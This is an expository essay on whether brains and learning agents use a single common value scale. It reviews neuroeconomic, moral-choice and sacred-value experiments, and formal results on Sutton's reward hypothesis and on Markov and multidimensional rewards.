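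An apparent value signal might also reflect something that tends to go with value, such as attention, vigour or surprise. Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, found an example in 28 people who accepted or rejected money paired with painful shocks. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked an offer's value when the offer appeared. When people committed to a choice, activity there tracked their confidence instead of the offer's value. Researchers who averaged activity over the whole trial could mistake one signal for the other.

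Even perfect controls would not solve another problem, which Hayden and Niv compare to relativity in physics. Researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with measured value. For example, training that only draws attention to a snack can make people choose it more often, and activity in value regions changes too. If the snack's value stayed the same, the neurons seem to follow preference instead, but if the training did change its value, it is hard to say how value differs from preference. Researchers have no independent measure of value that could show whether it changed.

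Hayden and Niv have a weaker case when they argue that neurons respond to how an option ranks among its alternatives. Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found in 1999 that neurons responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. Hayden and Niv interpret this as a signal of relative preference, which would come after the comparison and so could not be an input to it. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (2019), Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues showed monkeys two options in sequence and also found that many neurons tracked the difference in value once the second appeared.

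Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think the 1999 result reflects adjustment to the range of values on offer. The same reward produces a weak response when it is near the bottom of the current range and a strong one when it is near the top. Full adjustment seems to take 10 to 20 trials, so a neuron can respond consistently to a juice while the alternatives change from one trial to the next. Their explanation therefore also accounts for the later finding that responses did not depend on the alternative.

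If the brain compared these firing rates directly, a juice would seem worse whenever the experimenter introduced larger amounts of it. In the earlier example, A offers worth 4 would add only 4 spikes a second, while B offers worth 4 would add 8, so the monkey would prefer B. But *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range does not shift monkeys' preferences. Some later stage must therefore correct for the neurons' adjustment to the range. Any common scale depends on how the brain interprets these neurons' firing rates, and cannot be read directly from the rates themselves.

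### Learning what to do

Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals often learn a policy directly, without storing a value for each action. In an actor-critic model, one part of the learner, the critic, learns how much reward to expect in a situation as a whole and computes prediction errors. The other part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat an action after a positive error and less likely after a negative one.

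If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may come to choose the third every time, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. That choice is optimal, but the weights don't show that the fourth action is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

They cite an experiment in which people learned to choose within pairs of options, some of which won money and some of which lost it. Suppose one option wins €1 on 25 per cent of trials and is paired with one that wins on 75 per cent, while another loses €1 on 25 per cent of trials and is paired with one that loses on 75 per cent. People later tended to choose the option that lost 25 per cent of the time over the one that won 25 per cent of the time, although it lost €0.25 on average and the other won €0.25. A policy explains this, because the losing option had been the better choice in its pair.

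A learner that stores values relative to the average of each pair could also make this mistake, although Hayden and Niv say that value learning cannot explain it. The option that sometimes lost is €0.25 better than its pair's average, while the option that sometimes won is €0.25 worse. The experiment is therefore evidence against fixed values that carry over from one setting to another, but not against values in general.

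Policy learning still needs a common scale, because the critic has to receive a number for each reward before it can compute an error. If the four actions brought juice, warmth, company and money, something would have to put those outcomes in the same units. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency of reward in this sense, though they doubt that it has to meet economists' consistency requirements. An animal could therefore learn using a common scale without using one when it chooses.

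A stored policy also poorly explains preferences that change with the body's state, as they did in the salt-deprived rats. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) gave monkeys choices between bundles that each contained two kinds of reward. As the monkeys drank, they tired of one reward faster than the other, and their choices changed accordingly, as did the responses of their orbitofrontal neurons. A policy that took satiety as an input could produce this, but it would first have to learn what to choose at many levels of satiety.

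Hayden and Niv propose a test that would make these alternatives less plausible. If neurons carry value on a common scale, they should respond to a new combination of two offers, each worth 0.1 ml of juice, as they do to a single familiar offer of 0.2 ml. The animal would have had no chance to learn a response to the combination. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had done this experiment. The bundle experiments come close. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes individual cells that respond similarly to two bundles the monkey likes equally, although the bundles contain different amounts of each juice. But these responses could reflect preference alone, and do not show that the values of the parts add up.

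### Measures that rank goods differently

David Redish, Nathan Schultheiss and Evan Carter argue in *The Computational Complexity of Valuation and Motivational Forces in Decision-Making Processes* (2016) that different ways of measuring value rank goods differently, which shouldn't happen if one scale governed everything an animal did. A researcher can offer a rat two foods and see which it takes, or can keep raising the number of lever presses required for each food until the rat gives up. Suppose a rat makes up to 60 presses for a grain pellet and only 40 for sugar solution, yet drinks the sugar solution when offered both. The pellet would then rank higher in the lever-press test but lower in the choice test.

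Redish and colleagues propose that such conflicts arise because each method of measuring value engages a different decision system. Pressing a lever hundreds of times may depend heavily on habit, while choosing between two visible foods may involve approach reflexes or planning. If so, no method measures a true value that the others distort, and the open question is how several systems produce a single action.

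Such conflicts are evidence against a single scale for all behaviour, but not against a common scale for deliberate choice. A simpler explanation could be that a rat gets full faster on one food than the other. A long session of lever pressing would then measure its appetite after many rewards, while a single choice would measure its appetite before any.

Conflicts between two deliberate measures of value are more troubling for the idea of a common scale. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, whose work Hayden and Niv discuss, found that people often choose a bet with a high chance of a small win over one with a low chance of a large win, but put a higher price on the second. If both answers came from a single value for each bet, and naming a price raised every value by the same proportion, the order would stay the same. Pricing would therefore have to raise the second bet's value by a larger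 proportion, perhaps because people start from the size of the prize and don't reduce it enough for the low chance of winning. A defender of the common scale can accept that explanation, but it implies that people sometimes answer questions about value without simply consulting the scale.

Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct preferences when asked for them. Ordinary shopping offers some support. Hayden and Niv note that people often take so long to choose between brands of tuna that they could have earned more in that time than they could save on the tuna. If the brain routinely valued time and money in the same units, people should easily avoid this mistake.

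### A scale that depends on the setting

Lichtenstein and Slovic's conclusion is compatible with a limited form of the common-scale hypothesis, in which the brain compares different goods on one scale for the choice at hand but doesn't store a fixed value for each. The monkey recordings and the stimulation experiments support this fairly well for juices, and the imaging studies make it likely that people do something similar with food, consumer goods and money, including money they will receive later. All of these experiments used goods that the subjects were willing to exchange, so the results may not extend to things that people refuse to sell at any price.

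The exchange rates also seem to depend on the setting. They change with satiety and attention, values learned in one context can lead to poor choices in another, and people may choose one option but put a higher price on the other. The rate at which someone trades leisure for money might therefore depend on how it is measured. If people used a fixed scale, their rates would be the same whether they chose, named a price or worked for the result, as long as hunger, practice and the range of options were the same. Studies of choosing and pricing give some reason to expect that the rates would differ.

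The brain could have several reward functions even if it made choices on a perfectly stable scale. The neurons in the juice experiments could reflect the combined influence of systems that reward different things. If any one system gained or lost influence, the exchange rate between juices could change even though every system still rewarded the same things.

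## Moral choices and values people refuse to sell

When people talk about their values, they usually mean things like honesty, faith or the sanctity of life, and many would be insulted by an offer of money for them. It is an open question whether the brain puts these values on the same scale as food and money.

### An auction for beliefs

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) offered people real money to sign statements that contradicted their beliefs and tastes. The 43 participants, 32 of them in a brain scanner, first read 124 statements one at a time, without making any decision. The statements came in opposing pairs, some about trivial preferences, such as Coke or Pepsi, and others about belief in God or willingness to kill an innocent person. Participants then saw each pair together and picked the statement that was true of them.

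Participants learned only after the scan that they could sell these answers. For each one, they could name a price from $1 to $100 for switching to the opposite statement, or opt out. They rolled dice to get a number up to 100. If it was higher than their price, they sold the answer for that number of dollars, and the opposite statement went on a document they had to sign. The best strategy was to name their true price, as it is when people bid for a snack against a random price.

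Berns and colleagues classed an answer as sacred if the person refused to sell it, and as non-sacred if they named any price. On average, people offered to sell 58.6 per cent of their answers, but individuals ranged from 8.1 to 100 per cent. The statements they most often refused to sell concerned human life, especially the lives of children. When 28 of the scanned participants repeated their choices 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer for 96.4 per cent of their sacred values. They said they had decided by right and wrong for 73.2 per cent of their sacred values and 27.8 per cent of the answers they had been willing to sell.

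The researchers reasoned that if sacred values were just very large ordinary values, reading about them should produce the most activity in regions that track the value of goods. Instead, sacred statements produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which other studies link to thinking about people's beliefs, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps to retrieve rules. The right amygdala responded most to the opposites of sacred values, presumably the statements people found most repugnant. Parietal areas on both sides were more active for statements that people would sell. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex did not differ between the two kinds of statement.

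Berns and colleagues concluded that people retrieve sacred values as rules, without weighing costs and benefits. Their result for the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex held when they excluded statements about illegal acts, so people were not just recalling the law. But the participants were only reading at this stage. The orbitofrontal cortex responded no more to statements with a price than to those without one, possibly because participants had nothing to choose. The scans therefore can't show how it would respond if someone had to weigh her faith against money.

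The refusals are also less impressive because participants gave up little money by refusing. They received the average of their results across all 62 answers, including unsold ones, so selling one belief for $100 added only about $1.61 to their pay. Berns and colleagues acknowledge that averaging made each item worth little, although they had told participants to treat each one as worth between $1 and $100.

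### Lives and francs

God and Pepsi differ in many ways besides sacredness, but in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021) tried to make moral and financial choices as alike as possible. They scanned 25 students making both kinds of choice. In the financial task, students chose between 20 Swiss francs today and 20 to 120 francs after 1 to 180 days. In the moral task, they could end a coma patient's life support and use the organs to save between one and ten people, or leave the patient alone and let the others die. The patient's criminal record varied across six levels, from none to that of a serial killer.

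The researchers treated the patient's moral deservingness as the counterpart of delay:

value of saving the group = number of people saved / (1 + K × deservingness)

K measures how much a student cares about who the patient is. If K is 0.1, saving eight people is worth 4 when she rates the patient's deservingness at 10, but only 1 when she rates it at 70. This formula fitted the moral choices about as well as the matching formula fitted the financial ones. The students were therefore trading one moral consideration against another, rather than simply following a rule such as "never kill" or "always save more people".

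Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose with the value of delayed money, as in earlier studies. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction, the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose as the case for sparing the patient grew stronger, and these regions tracked moral value significantly more strongly than financial value. Activity in other areas, including the anterior insula, rose as the case for saving the group grew stronger, but did not differ significantly from the financial task. Ugazio and colleagues found no region that significantly tracked both kinds of value.

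The study had 25 participants, so its failure to find an overlap is weak evidence that none exists. It also compared overall activity, so it could have missed a shared fine-grained pattern like those other researchers have found for food and consumer goods. The tasks differed in more than morality, since one involved the students' own money and the other the lives of imaginary strangers. Ugazio and colleagues argue from earlier studies that such differences are unlikely to explain the results, but they accept that they can't tell from their experiment which feature of the moral task mattered.

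They also found no correlation between how steeply students discounted money for delay and how strongly they discounted lives for deservingness (r = −0.05), and took this as a sign of separate mechanisms. This is weak evidence, because there is no obvious reason why an impatient person should care more about a patient's criminal record, even if her brain converts everything into one quantity before she chooses.

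Greene and Young (2020) are sceptical of a special moral system. They see general systems for valuing actions and outcomes as central to moral thinking, and write that none of the neural systems involved has so far turned out to be specifically moral. Zoh, Chang and Crockett (2021), in *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, point out that brain imaging is too coarse to settle whether the same neurons value social and non-social outcomes. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because Ugazio and colleagues allow that the brain could compute moral value separately, then combine it with money in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when a choice requires both.

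### The price of a stranger's pain

Some experiments do require both. In Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, the sellers were trading in pain. According to the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, 80 people each made 150 to 160 choices between different sums of money and different numbers of electric shocks. Sometimes the shocks were for the person choosing and sometimes for an anonymous stranger, but the person choosing always got the money. The shocks were mildly painful, and the researchers carried out one of the choices at the end. On average, people accepted these prices per shock:

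| | Shock to oneself | Shock to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up to prevent a shock | 20p | 40p |
| Money required to add a shock | 30p | 50p |

One possible choice was between 7 shocks with £10 and 10 shocks with £15. The second option adds three shocks and £5, or about £1.67 per extra shock, so someone with average prices per shock would choose it even if the stranger received the shocks.

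These results show that people can trade a stranger's pain for money, and that most price it higher than their own pain. People wanted 10p more to add a shock than they would pay to prevent one, so the prices depend on the setting, as they do for ordinary goods. The same people gave only 20 per cent of their winnings to charity on average, so they were not generous in every situation.

Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, added the reverse trade, in which people could take shocks themselves to earn money for someone else. Their 63 participants were again more reluctant to profit from another person's pain than from their own. They were most reluctant to suffer for another person's profit, and how they behaved in that trade did not predict how they behaved when they could profit from another person's pain. A single number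 for how much a person cares about the stranger could not explain these results, but one reward function could if it gave separate weights to the person's own pain, their own money, the stranger's pain and the stranger's money.

Moral concern may also change how much people value money. Volz and colleagues describe a later imaging study by Crockett's group, in which activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex tracked profit from hurting others but not profit from hurting oneself. Its connection with the dorsal striatum was linked to a change in the striatum's response to money. A reward function that gave £5 the same value however it was earned would not capture this effect.

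People may not price harm in this way when nobody is offering them money. The 2026 imaging paper *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* warns that such experiments may lead people to think about morality in economic terms. After 150 choices between money and shocks, a participant has probably settled on an exchange rate, even if she didn't have one before the experiment.

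### Condemning an act and disliking its outcome

In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed that different forms of value learning lead people to condemn harmful acts and to dislike harmful outcomes. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, similarly linked judging an act by its outcome to model-based control, and judging the act itself to model-free control. A child who pushes other children sees them cry and gets scolded, so pushing comes to feel bad even when she isn't thinking about its effects.

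Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path, which will kill him. In another version, she can flip a switch that diverts the trolley towards one man on a side track. Count each death as −1, and suppose that experience has given pushing someone a stored value of −10, while flipping a switch and doing nothing have a stored value of 0. If she gives the two kinds of value equal weight, her options come out as follows:

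| Option | Value of the outcome | Stored value of the act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −10 | −5.5 |
| Flip the switch | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

She will flip the switch but refuse to push, although she counts deaths the same way both times. But she will push if there are 12 people on the track, because doing nothing then averages −6.

Like the conflict between habit and planning, this one doesn't require two reward functions. A single reward function could assign negative value both to deaths and to the tears and scoldings that made pushing feel bad. The stored value of pushing would then summarize ordinary pushes and be a poor guide to this unusual case.

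Patricia Lockwood and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*. People relied more on model-free control when learning to avoid electric shocks for a stranger than when learning to avoid them for themselves. The more they relied on it for the stranger, the more they tended to reject harming one person as a means of helping several (r = 0.37). This fits the idea, but the analysis was exploratory and the confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.62, so the true relationship could be very weak.

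Stored values also don't fully explain moral rules. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* links model-free control to rule-based decisions, and proposes that people learn from results when to trust rules and when to weigh costs and benefits. Yet someone can adopt a rule against selling a kidney after one conversation, without ever having sold one or seen the consequences of a sale. Such a rule is closer to the retrieved knowledge that Berns and colleagues describe than to a value learned by trial and error.

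Another objection is that people may refuse to sacrifice one person because of how they judge outcomes, without being averse to the act itself. Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, asked 68 people in South Korea to allocate time in a painful cold-water test to either one person or each member of a group of three or four. For example, they might choose between 60 seconds for one person and 40 seconds for each of three, or 120 in total. People chose the group on 59 per cent of trials, accepting more pain in total to stop one person from bearing a disproportionate share. On some trials, one option would go ahead unless they pressed a button, and they showed no general preference for letting it happen.

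Zoh and colleagues suggest that many refusals that researchers have attributed to a ban on harmful acts may instead reflect concern for whoever would be worst off. That concern alone can't explain the footbridge case, because the worst-off person dies whichever option the bystander chooses. But their model also includes a limit on how much extra harm a person thinks it acceptable to impose on one individual, which could explain her refusal to push. Their finding about the button is less of a problem for Cushman's account, since pressing a button, like flipping a switch, has no history of hurting people.

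The bystander might also prefer to do nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a model that separates such general preferences from concern for rules and consequences. Crockett adds a reflexive Pavlovian system, which might hold the bystander back, much as the threat of a loss makes it easier to hold still. To test whether the stored value of pushing matters, researchers could replace the push with a trapdoor that the bystander opens with a switch. The same man would die in the same way, and the bystander would still have to act, so if more people were willing to open the trapdoor than to push, the difference would probably come from the act of pushing.

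### What a refusal can show

Someone who turns down every offer of money for her faith has still ranked the options, since she prefers keeping it. Her refusal therefore doesn't show that faith and money are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Incomparability would matter for the theorems about reward functions, which assume that an agent can rank any two options. It would look more like being unable to choose between a career in medicine and one in music, and staying just as undecided when music pays an extra £500 a year. She can't have seen the two careers as equally good, because the £500 would then have broken the tie.

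A firm refusal could mean that she has a very high price, or that she follows a rule which stops her from comparing at all. She might also dislike how a sale would look. These explanations predict different behaviour if the experimenter changes the offer:

| Reason for refusing | The offer keeps growing | The sale would protect more of the same value | Nobody could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high price | Accepts eventually | Accepts | Still refuses |
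| Rule against selling | Refuses | Refuses | Still refuses |
| Concern for appearances | Accepts if the money outweighs the embarrassment | Depends on how it would look | Accepts more readily |

In the third column, the experimenter might ask her to renounce her faith on paper so that five fellow believers don't have to. The experimenter can also use this offer to identify someone who ranks faith above any amount of money but has no rule against trading it, because that person would refuse every cash offer but accept this exchange.

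Few laboratories can offer people a million dollars to give up a value, but they can offer a small payment for accepting a small risk of having to give it up. For example, a religious woman might be offered $20 to accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of having to renounce her faith. If renouncing it would be as bad for her as losing $1 million, the risk is equivalent to losing about $10, and she should accept. If she has a rule against putting her faith up for sale, she should refuse, whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

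Existing experiments fall far short of this. With the $100 ceiling that Berns and colleagues used, someone who wanted $10,000 for her answer would have opted out, just like someone who would never sell. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher ceiling would have made little difference, because the prices people named became rarer towards $100, but those prices come only from answers that people were willing to sell for $100 or less.

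Response times don't settle whether people are following a rule or setting a very high price either. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated how willing they were to fight and die for various causes. They took 4.72 seconds on average for sacred values and 5.49 for others, and their dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was less active for sacred values. A rule that cuts deliberation short would have this effect, but so would a very high price, since an offer far below someone's price is easy to refuse. The inferior frontal gyrus was also less active for sacred values, whereas Berns and colleagues found more activity for them in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which includes part of that gyrus. Berns's participants were reading statements rather than rating causes, but the conflict still makes it harder to treat activity there as a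 sign of a sacred value.

There is better evidence on whether concern for appearances explains these choices. Crockett and colleagues' participants knew their choices would stay secret, yet they still wanted more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. Concern for their reputation therefore can't explain all of their reluctance, though they may have cared how they looked to themselves. In Berns and colleagues' auction, people had to sign a printed list of their answers, so some may have refused to sell because they were embarrassed to put their name to a statement.

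Getting the explanation wrong would lead to bad predictions. A reward function fitted to someone's refusals could reproduce them all by valuing her faith at $10 million. If she was following a rule instead, the same function would wrongly predict that she would accept $20 for a one-in-a-million risk of having to renounce her faith.

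## When several drives can be written as one reward function

If someone follows a rule against selling her faith, a reward function that puts a very high price on it would not capture her values. A better-designed reward function might, or perhaps none could. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which implies that some reward function always will. Under this hypothesis, any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time.

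The hypothesis is a version of the as-if claim, since it doesn't require a brain to compute the number. Whether it is true depends on what the reward has to reproduce and what it may depend on.

### Rewarding an agent for what it does anyway

If a reward function only has to reproduce behaviour, we can nearly always find one, because any agent with a fixed rule maximises a reward for following that rule. If the reward is +1 for each step that follows the rule and −1 for any other, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9, an agent that always follows the rule collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that breaks the rule only at the first step collects 8.

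This reward can't predict behaviour, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the agent does. The pigeons that kept pecking a lit key, and so lost their food, were maximising a reward for pecking, but they would have been maximising a reward for holding back if they had done that instead. The idea that pigeons maximise food is more useful because it could be wrong. It predicts that they will learn to hold back, and in the experiment they did not.

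Even this trick works only if the behaviour is fixed and involves no chance. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. This random strategy can be the best one only if all three gestures bring the same reward. But then always playing rock is just as good, so no reward of this kind makes the random strategy the only best one.

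Skalse and Abate also argue that a useful reward must rank the alternatives as well as pick out the best behaviour, because learners in complicated environments rarely find the best behaviour. Suppose a father's rule is to collect his son from school at half past three. A reward of +1 for doing so and −1 for anything else would favour the right behaviour, but it would treat arriving a minute late as no better than leaving the boy there all night.

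### Four conditions on preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as a ranking of possible histories, where a history is the whole sequence of what an agent observes and does. Agents rarely control exactly what happens, so the ranking also has to cover gambles between histories. The paper begins with four conditions from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

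Completeness means that the agent can rank any two options, with ties allowed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) doubts that people can always do this, and asks how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. It quotes the philosopher Ruth Chang's point that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass. Someone who can't choose between two careers, and still can't when one pays slightly more, fails this condition.

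Transitivity means that if she prefers a first option to a second, and the second to a third, she also prefers the first to the third. Several drives can break this condition even if each is perfectly consistent. Suppose three drives vote on what the dieter buys:

| Drive | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Bun | Pastry | Tart |
| Thrift | Pastry | Tart | Bun |
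| Health | Tart | Bun | Pastry |

The bun beats the pastry by two votes to one, the pastry beats the tart, and the tart beats the bun. No reward function over the three foods could reproduce this cycle. But no cycle could arise if each drive scored every food and the dieter bought the one with the highest total. Whether a single reward function can represent the three drives therefore depends on how they combine.

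Independence concerns gambles that share a possible outcome. Suppose someone prefers a concert to a film, but rain would cancel either one and leave her at home. Independence requires her to prefer the concert ticket whatever the chance of rain, as long as it might stay dry. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the condition by imagining that the outcome is already settled but nobody has seen it yet. Her choice of ticket makes no difference if it is raining, and she will be glad she chose the concert if it is dry.

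People sometimes violate the independence condition. Abel and colleagues cite a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a common version, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. In each choice, the two options share an 89 per cent chance of the same outcome, which is £1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part should not affect the preference, so nobody who satisfies the condition would make both choices.

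Suppose someone prefers getting a free coffee from across the road to staying where she is, and prefers staying to being run over. Continuity requires that some chance of being run over would make her indifferent between crossing and staying. Most of us seem to meet this condition, since we cross roads for trivial reasons. Someone violates it if she would not accept even the tiniest risk to her faith for any amount of money.

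If a ranking meets all four conditions, we can assign every history a number u so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average u. The ranking determines these numbers except for their zero point and unit, which we can choose freely, as with temperature scales.

Bowling and colleagues do not think that human irrationality refutes the reward hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about goals, and people can fail to act on their goals. This is a fair defence, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because someone who chooses as Allais described may be making a mistake or may have a goal that no reward can represent.

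### Rewards that depend on the past

The number u applies to a whole history, while a reward arrives at each step. To get from one to the other, Bowling and colleagues define the reward for an event t, following a history h, as the change it makes to u:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history with t added at the end. These rewards add up to the u of the whole history, apart from a constant, because the terms in the middle cancel. The four conditions therefore guarantee a single reward function, as long as the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

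Suppose someone wants to eat meat at exactly one meal a day and doesn't mind which. Let u be 1 if she has had meat exactly once that day and 0 otherwise.

| Lunch | Dinner | Reward at lunch | Reward at dinner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | Meat | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Meat | No meat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No meat | Meat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No meat | No meat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Meat at dinner might bring a person a reward of −1 if she had meat at lunch and 1 if she didn't. The moral value of many acts also depends on the past. Giving a neighbour £20 repays a debt if the giver borrowed the money last week, and is a present if she didn't. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the whole past.

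Most models of learning use a simpler kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. It cannot express the goal about meat. Suppose meat adds *a* to the day's total at lunch and *b* at dinner. Then *b* must be negative for meat only at lunch to be better than meat at both meals, but positive for meat only at dinner to be better than none. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives a counterexample with the same structure, in which the acceptable policies take opposite actions in two situations.

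For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, about time. In terms of u, it is:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Because γ(t) must lie between 0 and 1, an earlier event can shrink the difference in value between two futures but can't enlarge or reverse it. If someone would rather spend the evening at the opera than at home, having already taken a tedious bus journey should not make her prefer home. The goal about meat breaks this condition. If dinner were the only meal of the day, meat would be better than no meat by 1, but after meat at lunch it is worse by 1, so γ would have to be −1.

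If all five conditions hold, the value of a future is the reward for its first event plus a discounted value for the rest, as in the standard model of learning. The discount can vary between events. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar result from a condition they call memorylessness, which means that an agent comparing futures can ignore how it reached its present situation. They allow an event to enlarge the difference between two futures as well as shrink it.

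An agent that breaks the fifth condition can often meet it if we describe its situation more fully. If we replace "dinner" with "dinner after a meal with meat" or "dinner after a meal without meat", a Markov reward can express the goal. For bodily needs, the state of the body provides this fuller description. A rat's sodium level, for example, reflects what it has eaten. The body has no similar measure of who owes money to whom, so a reward for repaying debts has to rely on memory.

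### Several rewards with thresholds

Giving the agent two rewards also makes the goal about meat easy to express without any memory. Each meal with meat adds 1 to the first reward and −1 to the second, and the day's totals must be at least 1 and at least −1, respectively. A day with one such meal meets both thresholds. A day with none fails the first, and a day with two fails the second.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several Markov rewards with thresholds can separate a list of acceptable policies from a list of unacceptable ones under two conditions. The policies must not involve chance, and no acceptable policy may lead the agent to do the same things in the same situations exactly as often as an unacceptable one does. The number of rewards needed is at most the number of unacceptable policies. A single Markov reward cannot always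 separate the two lists, even with a threshold.

The restriction to policies without chance matters because the thresholds apply to averages. If the person in the example tossed a coin at each meal, she would average one meal with meat a day and meet both thresholds. But on half of all days she would have meat twice or not at all, which she wanted to avoid.

### A limit on average risk

Thresholds on averages can also break independence. Suppose a forager wants as much food as possible, as long as her expected risk is at most 0.1. She prefers any option within the limit to any option that exceeds it.

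| Option | Expected food | Expected risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | No |
| B | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Even chance of A or C | 5 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Even chance of B or C | 2 | 0 | Yes |

She prefers B to A because A is too risky. But she prefers an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C, because both are within the risk limit and the first brings more food. Mixing each option with C reverses her preference. No values for A, B and C can reproduce this, since if u(B) is greater than u(A), then ½u(B) + ½u(C) must be greater than ½u(A) + ½u(C). Giving the reward access to the whole history would not help, because the proof that such a reward exists depends on independence, which her preferences violate.

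The limit can also break continuity. If an option D offers 6 units of food and a risk of exactly 0.1, she prefers D to B and B to A. But any chance of getting A instead of D raises the expected risk above 0.1, and she then prefers B. So no gamble between A and D is exactly as good to her as B.

If a single reward replaces the limit on risk with a penalty, it can make the right plan tie for best but cannot make it the only best plan. Among all mixtures of A and B, an even chance of each gives her the most food within the limit, with 7 units of food and a risk of 0.1. If the penalty is 30 units of food per unit of risk, A is worth 10 − 6 = 4, the same as B. The even chance is also worth 4, so she has no reason to prefer it to A or B alone. With a higher penalty she would always choose B, and with a lower one she would always choose A.

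Hamidi and Deacon use a similar case, an animal that gathers food within a risk budget, to argue that a single reward can fail to represent drives that act as limits. They argue that having many drives does not by itself cause this failure.

This argument needs more support, because a lethal limit, such as one on body temperature, is different from a limit on average risk. An animal could have a reward of −1,000 for dying, trade small risks of death for food, and still meet all the conditions. To break independence as the forager does, the animal would have to count outcomes that chance had already ruled out. If the forager takes the even chance of A or C and gets A, she faces a risk of 0.2, which is twice her limit. She keeps to the limit only by averaging in C, the safe outcome she didn't get.

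An experimenter could look for this in animals. On some days the animal would choose between A and B directly. On other days it would make the same choice in advance, knowing that half the time it would get neither. If the animal understood the odds, was equally hungry each time, and still reliably switched from B to A when choosing in advance, no single reward could explain its preferences.

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that completeness fails, because evolution fills separate niches with species that nobody can rank against one another. This seems true of grass and grasshoppers, but for completeness the theorem only requires that a particular grasshopper can rank the options it faces, and their argument does not settle whether it can.

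### Goals that are not weighted sums

Skalse and Abate considered goals that depend only on the expected totals of several Markov rewards. They proved that a single Markov reward can rank all policies the same way as such a goal only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of the original rewards. Goals that usually don't meet this condition include maximizing the lowest total, reaching as many thresholds as possible, and using a second reward only to break ties in the first.

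Suppose a hiker can take one of three routes. The first leads to 10 units of food and no water, the second to 10 units of water and no food, and the third to 4 units of each. She cares most about whichever she will have less of, so she takes the third. If her reward were a weighted sum, with a weight of w on food and 1 − w on water, the routes would score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever the weights, one of the first two scores at least 5, so she would never take the third.

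A single reward can still work for someone who needs both food and water if the reward is the change in the smaller of her two totals. She gets no reward for drinking 4 units of water before she has any food, then a reward of 4 for eating 4 units of food. The smaller total stays at 0 on each of the other routes, so she prefers the third. The proof doesn't exclude this reward because the proof assumes a fixed description of the agent's situation. The hiker's reward needs a description that includes what she has already eaten and drunk, which her body registers through hunger and thirst. Keramati and Gutkin's drive function is a single reward in the same sense.

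The two versions of the hiker's goal lead to different choices when chance is involved. If she tosses a coin to choose between the first two routes, she gets an average of 5 units of food and 5 of water. If she wanted to make the smaller expected total as large as possible, she would prefer the coin toss to the third route, even though the toss is certain to leave her with either no food or no water. The single reward based on what she has consumed gives the coin toss a value of 0. Maximizing the smaller expected total is the goal that a single reward can't represent, and in this case it is also much less sensible.

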